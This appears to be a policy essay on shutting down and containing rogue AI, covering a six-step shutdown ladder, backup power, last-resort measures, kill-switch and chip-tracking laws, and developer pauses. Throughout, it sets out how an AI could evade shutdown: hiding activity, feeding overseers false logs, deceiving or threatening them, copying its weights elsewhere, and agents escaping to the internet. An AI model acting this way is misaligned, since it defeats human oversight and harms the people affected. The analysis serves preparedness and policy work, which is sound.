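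If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10,000 chips working at full speed could finish the training in about 69 days. Holding the finished model takes only 13 chips. They would need about 146 years to train it, but they can run it as soon as it is trained. At one kilowatt per chip, the training site draws 10 megawatts, which an electricity company has to plan for, while the 13 chips draw 13 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers.

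A popular chatbot needs large data centres because it has millions of users, but an AI acting on its own behalf might need only a few copies of itself. Closing the site where a developer trained a model therefore doesn't stop anyone from running it at a much smaller site. A small site, with 13 chips for example, limits how much work the AI can do, but it is difficult to find by looking for unusual electricity use.

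### A ladder with the power cut at the top

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what US officials could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The white paper, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity fast enough.

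The white paper treats a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
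| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
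| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The sixth step matters only if the earlier ones fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer refuses to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned monitoring and credentials against the developer they belong to, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

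A capable AI could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data so they see no reason to order one.

#### When cutting the power would help

The white paper is mainly about what it calls a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify. Officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake, and nobody would want to black out a data centre over a small danger.

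In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't work because nobody has a complete list of them, and the original developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's version of the model or the rented machines.

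The data centre's operator could still switch off the machines, which would be much more precise than cutting power to the whole building. If the operator refuses, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues consider disconnecting the data centre from the grid a weak backstop at best.

One paper identifies five ways an order to shut down an AI system could fail, including backup power, hardware that is hard to find, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The first two are physical problems that a new law wouldn't remove by itself, though a law could require operators to record who is using which machines.

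The conclusion applies only to US law and US facilities. The white paper also assumes that the AI can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, though it acknowledges that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. The study is discouraging even though it leaves out these hardest cases. It gives much less reason to doubt that owners who want to switch off their own machines could do so, since they don't need a court order.

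### Backup power and the damage from a sudden cut

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Outages in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, show that data centres can run on backup power for days. In July 2024, one piece of equipment failed on a transmission line, and 60 data centres that had together been drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their generators at once, according to Quartz (2026). A year later, a substation fire in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days, as Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

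Several days is more than enough time for an AI with a fast network connection to copy its weights elsewhere, so it makes sense that the ladder puts disconnecting the network before cutting the power. If the network stays up, an AI could take the loss of grid power as a sign that it needs to move.

The generators also belong to the data centre, so an operator who refuses to switch off the machines can keep them running through a power cut. This makes a power cut least effective when it is needed, since a cooperative operator could switch off the machines without one. Even if nobody is there, the generators start automatically. Officials would then have to enter the building or stop fuel deliveries.

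Disconnecting many data centres at once could also harm people who have nothing to do with them. Power stations must constantly match supply to demand, so suddenly losing 1,500 megawatts of demand can destabilise a grid just as losing supply can. After such a loss in 2024, the grid operator and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a single data centre disconnected from the same regional grid.

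A utility could reduce this risk to the grid by disconnecting sites in stages, but that would give the AI more time. If the utility disconnected 1,500 megawatts in ten equal steps, 15 minutes apart, the last sites would lose power two and a quarter hours after the first. Cutting power to a shared building would also stop machines belonging to other customers, who might include hospitals or banks.

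### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

If an AI had spread around the world, a government might consider much more destructive measures. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), assesses three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It considers only an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

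#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. That could destroy small components, but a windowless building with metal siding would reduce both the field and the induced voltage about tenfold. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, so they might survive a pulse that destroyed much of the equipment around them.

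A single explosion could spread a weak pulse over more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of those would receive at least three quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

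The pulses would probably badly damage the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover sooner than people would. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to the sites where the AI is running would be better if people know where those sites are.

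#### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet could stop an AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. It would not destroy existing copies, and people would have to search for them without the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

One way to shut down the internet is to attack the system networks use to share routes to particular addresses. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change, and a capable AI might set up other routes through smaller networks.

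Another option is to attack the directory that translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. This looks more achievable, because twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers and nine of them are based in the United States. However, other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also avoid the problem by storing the numerical addresses it needed. The directory exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it might hinder them more than the AI.

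The last option is to disconnect the physical links. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. These could still carry text and small files, though copying a large model's weights would be much slower.

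All three would interfere with finance, public safety, traffic control and the systems that run power and water supplies. People can prepare for some of this disruption by making those services work without the internet, which would also give an AI fewer systems to attack.

#### AI tools that fight the AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power to leave less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Neither exists, and both would need advanced hacking skills.

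These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work. A hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices. But a tool independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape human control, and restrictions to prevent this could make it lose.

| Last resort | Intended effect | Likely damage | Main doubt |
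|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroy the AI's hardware or power supply | Loss of power and communications; possible nuclear war | Buildings may shield the computers |
| Internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Disruption of most essential services | The AI may find other routes, and existing copies survive |
| Specialised AI | Starve or delete the AI | Stolen computing power; possible second loss of control | The tools don't exist and may lose |

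Vermeer's assessment relies on published research and reasoning because nobody can safely test most of these measures. It covers only actions one country could take quickly, so it doesn't show that prepared governments acting together would fail. It suggests that the chance of physically switching off an AI falls steeply once the AI has spread, and Vermeer concludes that prevention is most important.

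### A rehearsal at RAND

RAND has also tested how experienced people might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first advised the president on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second round, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

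The participants preferred different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or somebody else. For instance, someone who suspects China may want to threaten retaliation, while someone who suspects a rogue AI may want China's help shutting down computers there. Such confusion about who is responsible is realistic, since OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own tests.

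Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. They wanted to have in place beforehand a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, infrastructure with secure communications and backup systems, and a detailed plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. They thought the United States had not done the work needed to make or carry out such a plan.

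The exercise can't show how likely a shutdown is to succeed, because the designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread. It is better evidence of what officials would lack. RAND's earlier *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise advises developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

### What the law provides for

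A Democrat and a Republican introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require some developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall.

The US AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the system down completely, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps in proportion to the danger. The Secretary could issue an order if, for example, an AI sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

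Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

The bill would cover an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These conditions leave out some important cases. The mid-sized firm in the white paper's example would probably earn too little to be covered. The original developer might be covered, but it would have no control over the firm's version. The bill might also miss an unreleased model that a developer is testing internally, even though the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill involved experimental models.

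Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. This criticism only partly applies to the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to have working controls. But those controls correspond to the first three steps of the ladder, and the bill does little about an AI running in a building that its developer doesn't control.

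Electricity law comes closer to a physical switch. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets a utility cut their supply during a severe shortage. But the law is meant to prevent blackouts, and a data centre can keep running on its own generators. The threshold is also more than 5,000 times the 13 kilowatts needed to run one copy of a large model.

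The US Energy Department also has emergency powers over the grid. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the department issued six emergency authorisations to two large grid operators between May and July 2026, as demand from data centres rose, but that the operators had not needed to use them. Powers designed for a heat wave may be a useful model for an AI emergency, but it is unclear whether they would let an official lawfully disconnect a particular data centre because of the software it runs.

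### Attacks on the switch and misuse of it

An off switch gives power to whoever controls it. A government could use one to punish a company it disliked, and a hostile state that took control of one could stop services that millions of people rely on. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the Kill Switch Act is far more likely to be misused or to create unforeseen problems than to stop an emergency.

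Supporters can reply that the bill would require orders to be proportionate and would leave the company to carry them out, so officials would have no direct access to its servers. A hacker who broke into Homeland Security therefore couldn't shut down an AI system directly, although a convincing forged order might still do some damage.

The same design makes the switch less reliable, because it works only if the developer is willing and able to act. A switch that officials could operate directly would avoid this problem but would be easier to misuse. On-site physical switches are a reasonable compromise for a single building, since an attacker would have to reach the breaker, but someone has to be there to operate them.

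Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could have a built-in switch that stops it unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. If each of the 525,600 messages in a year had an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, a chip would have about a 41% chance of stopping needlessly at least once that year. Engineers could largely solve this problem by making the chip stop only at the third missed message.

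A deliberate attack is harder to deal with. A hostile state might try to silence the sender and stop every chip, while a rogue AI might try to take over the sender and keep its own chips running. Suppose there are three senders, and either attacker has an independent 10% chance of defeating each one:

| Messages a chip needs to keep running | Chance of a forced shutdown | Chance of a blocked shutdown |
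|---|---|---|
| From any one sender | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| From at least two senders | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| From all three senders | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two messages gives reasonable protection against both attackers if the senders don't share a weakness. Someone who feared extinction far more than an interruption to business might still want to require all three. The owner of a hospital's computers would probably want the opposite, but exempting hospitals would give an AI a reason to run there. Vermeer notes a similar problem with digital vermin. An off switch built into the vermin could help people remove them after the crisis, but it could also help the rogue AI defeat them.

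Thierer also objects that companies might meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer, which he calls a "false baseline of safety". One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bill, expects more competition, because developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and sell them in higher-stakes markets. This argument may help win votes, but it is also close to the worry that safety measures encourage people to give AI more power.

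## Whether developers and governments will keep constraints in place

A developer has a commercial reason to keep an off switch if it makes customers trust the developer's agents more. But most physical constraints make an AI less useful, so they cost the owner money for as long as they stay in place. Even an owner who keeps every constraint can't stop a rival from building the same system without them.

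### Why constraints erode

A connected AI can act on its own answers, so it earns its owner more than an air-gapped one. The owner collects the extra income but bears only a small part of the added risk. Suppose connecting an AI earns its owner an extra $2 billion a year and raises the yearly chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the added risk costs its shareholders an average of $1 billion a year, which is less than the extra income, so the company could estimate the risk correctly and still connect the AI. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the average cost to everyone else is about $100 billion a year, even if the catastrophe destroys only one year's output.

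Competition can also undo the benefit of one developer's restraint. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 4.9%. If one of them halves its own risk by isolating its system, the total falls to 4.4%. But if its customers move to the other four, and the extra money lets them build faster, raising their risks to 1.2% each, the total becomes 5.2%. With these numbers, restraint increases the total risk if it raises each rival's risk by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

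Nobody has measured this effect, but Anthropic gave much the same reasoning when it weakened its own safety policy.

### What developers have loosened

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This pledge isn't a physical constraint, but keeping it could leave a lot of expensive hardware idle.

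Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy adds that this has not yet happened, which means Anthropic gave up the pledge because of competition it expected.

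Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case it has to match them. "Highly capable" means roughly that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research by AI had doubled the pace of progress. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

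AI products have moved in the same direction. ChatGPT couldn't browse the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and OpenAI began adding web access the following year. Many of OpenAI's recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse and use apps for customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is a clear example of the risk Sienicki and Sienicki warned about, that operators may widen a system's role after they deploy it. The original limit was removed by the developer to make a better product, not by an attacker or an escaping AI.

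### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also paused some of its own work after security incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it put its largest planned training run on hold and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The higher security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, after another agent reached the internet, OpenAI halted training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable models.

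Most of these pauses are over:

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Work with tools for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
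| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | Released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills | Several weeks | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | High-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most resumed by early September, some still paused then |
| Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Start moved from November to January |

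The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September halt. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports the status of Anthropic's tests, and a Russian-language report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), gives the status of its training environments.

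Every pause known to have ended lasted less than two months. These pauses gave developers time to repair their barriers but did little to slow the long-term growth of AI's power. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and in October they said they hadn't verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

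After holding back a model, a company may have little time before it needs a new product. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the replacement less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI rushed the replacement, which may well have fixed the fault.

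One constraint has outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored web pages, without internet access, and plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It didn't say what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget. The isolation still appears to rely on software rather than an air gap, because agents that OpenAI used to test the new defences found routes to the live internet. OpenAI then closed those routes.

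OpenAI says training and most testing don't need the live internet, so the company loses relatively little by going without it there. Its products still browse the web. This fits the idea that constraints last longest where the owner loses least by keeping them, although two months is too short to test that properly.

#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but still did some of what it had promised when it announced a delay to its next model nine months later, on 30 November. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the field needs to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up highly restricted computing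 clusters for its most sensitive models.

Restraint may also cost less than its critics expect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the pause, though rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend. One morning's share price can't show that investors reward caution, and Amodei himself described "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

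Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He obviously benefits if people believe this. The mechanism is still plausible for cheap practices that recruits can see, but less so for an air gap that would cut off most of a company's customers.

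A leading developer that wants to be cautious has little time to spare. Amodei says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

He proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. A company whose rivals don't have to wait is likely to choose a much shorter period than it would recommend for everyone.

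### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results. One aim of the monitoring is to keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.

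The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", and its controls don't appear to apply to the wider AI industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord could help people notice a failing barrier, but none of its four layers requires anyone to disconnect a machine or limit its hardware.

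At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make the accord easier to check, because if a company misses one, the public will at least know what it had agreed to do.

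The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned that they could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. The concern is fair for costly requirements, because a large developer can afford a shielded building and a small one might not. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power would spare most small companies.

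Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. Such a law would also bind a developer's domestic rivals, which no company can do alone.

### Laws that track chips

The Chip Security Act would create a more physical control by directing the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, the Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

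The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia already has its own tracking software, so at least some tracking is clearly feasible. The draft would also allow facility inspections or company statements instead of signals from the chip, and a statement is much easier to falsify.

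Chip companies also object because the wider set of restrictions would reduce their sales. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. These companies have political influence, and in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a different chip bill from the defence package.

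Supporters of chip controls can reply that few companies have to comply. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a handful of firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron supply the equipment. Inspecting a few manufacturers is far easier than inspecting every programmer who might train a model. But these firms are in different countries, so several governments have to cooperate. The Match Act, another of the bills, would press US allies to restrict sales of this equipment to China, which could give China more reason to develop its own.

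These laws are meant to keep chips from China, so they would do little to contain an AI that an American company runs in its own data centre. Location checks also cannot stop a customer in another country from renting a chip over the internet, because the chip stays where its owner says it is. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese firms already rent chips this way. A separate bill would let the Commerce Department regulate the practice.

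Still, a government that wanted to cap computing power would first need to know where the chips are, and tracking them would provide part of that information.

### Limits that several countries share

A national law doesn't bind developers in other countries. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also estimates that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If that is right, the United States could slow all its developers together for several months without losing its lead.

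The lead might last longer than those months suggest. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. It suggests that domestic regulation could come first and expand into an international agreement. The argument would be weaker if Chinese developers relied mainly on their own research.

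An international limit on computing hardware would need countries to declare their chips and let inspectors count them. The count would have to be very accurate. Suppose countries hold 10 million advanced chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and inspectors lose track of some of them:

| Share of chips missing | Number missing | Power needed at 1 kilowatt each | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
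|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 28 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 12 days |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 116 days |

These figures assume that the chips run at full speed and that the owner can link them together. A large violation would be quick but would use enough electricity to be hard to hide, while a small one would be easier to hide but would take months, giving inspectors longer to find it. That is encouraging for a treaty at first, but if training efficiency tripled every year, then a year later 1,000 hidden chips could match the same 116-day run in about 39 days. Inspectors would then have to search faster or count chips more accurately.

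Inspectors could begin with site visits and records of chip sales, since verification inside the chips has unsolved security problems. But the governments have to want the agreement in the first place. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but that doesn't limit anyone's hardware. Amodei wants cooperation with China alongside continued export controls. China might see little reason to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres while the United States denies it chips, unless the agreement offered something in return.

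### If people hand over power willingly

People could lose control to AI even if no barrier fails. Jan Kulveit and several co-authors called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, who can strike, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. As AI systems take over more of this work, institutions need people less, and people lose much of their influence over them.

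People could hand control to AI gradually, without any AI planning it or seeking power. Each employer or official hands over a task because an AI does it better or more cheaply, and those who refuse fall behind. If people gave up a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, no year would look much more alarming than the one before, but they would still make only about 12% of their original decisions after 20 years and 0.5% after 50.

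People might also give AI the job of containing AI. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. An AI could then decide whether an air gap was still needed, even while the air gap was intact.

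People can delegate a task and keep power over it. A business owner, for example, can dismiss an accountant they have hired. Bales's distinction between power to do things and power over people applies here too. The danger depends largely on whether people can take the work back. That becomes harder once nobody remembers how to do the work, or once the institutions that would have to decide to take it back no longer need people's consent.

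Losing influence could make human extinction more likely, because people would have less power to object if AI systems began to use land, energy or food in ways that threatened them.

An air gap does little against this, but other physical constraints could still help:

- **Withheld machinery:** a weapon that fires only when two people turn their keys leaves the final decision with them, even if an AI advised them to fire.
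- **A cap on computing power:** if there is too little hardware to run AI systems for every job, employers still need people. Better methods weaken this limit every year.
- **Expiring licences:** someone has to decide regularly whether to renew them, which helps only if the answer is sometimes no.
- **Manual controls:** a water company that keeps hand-operated valves, and staff who know how to use them, can switch off its AI without cutting off the water.

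Regular practice at working without AI would make an off switch more credible. If a hospital worked without AI one day a month, its staff would keep skills they might need in an emergency. But a competing hospital could save money by skipping the practice, so a government would probably have to require it of both.
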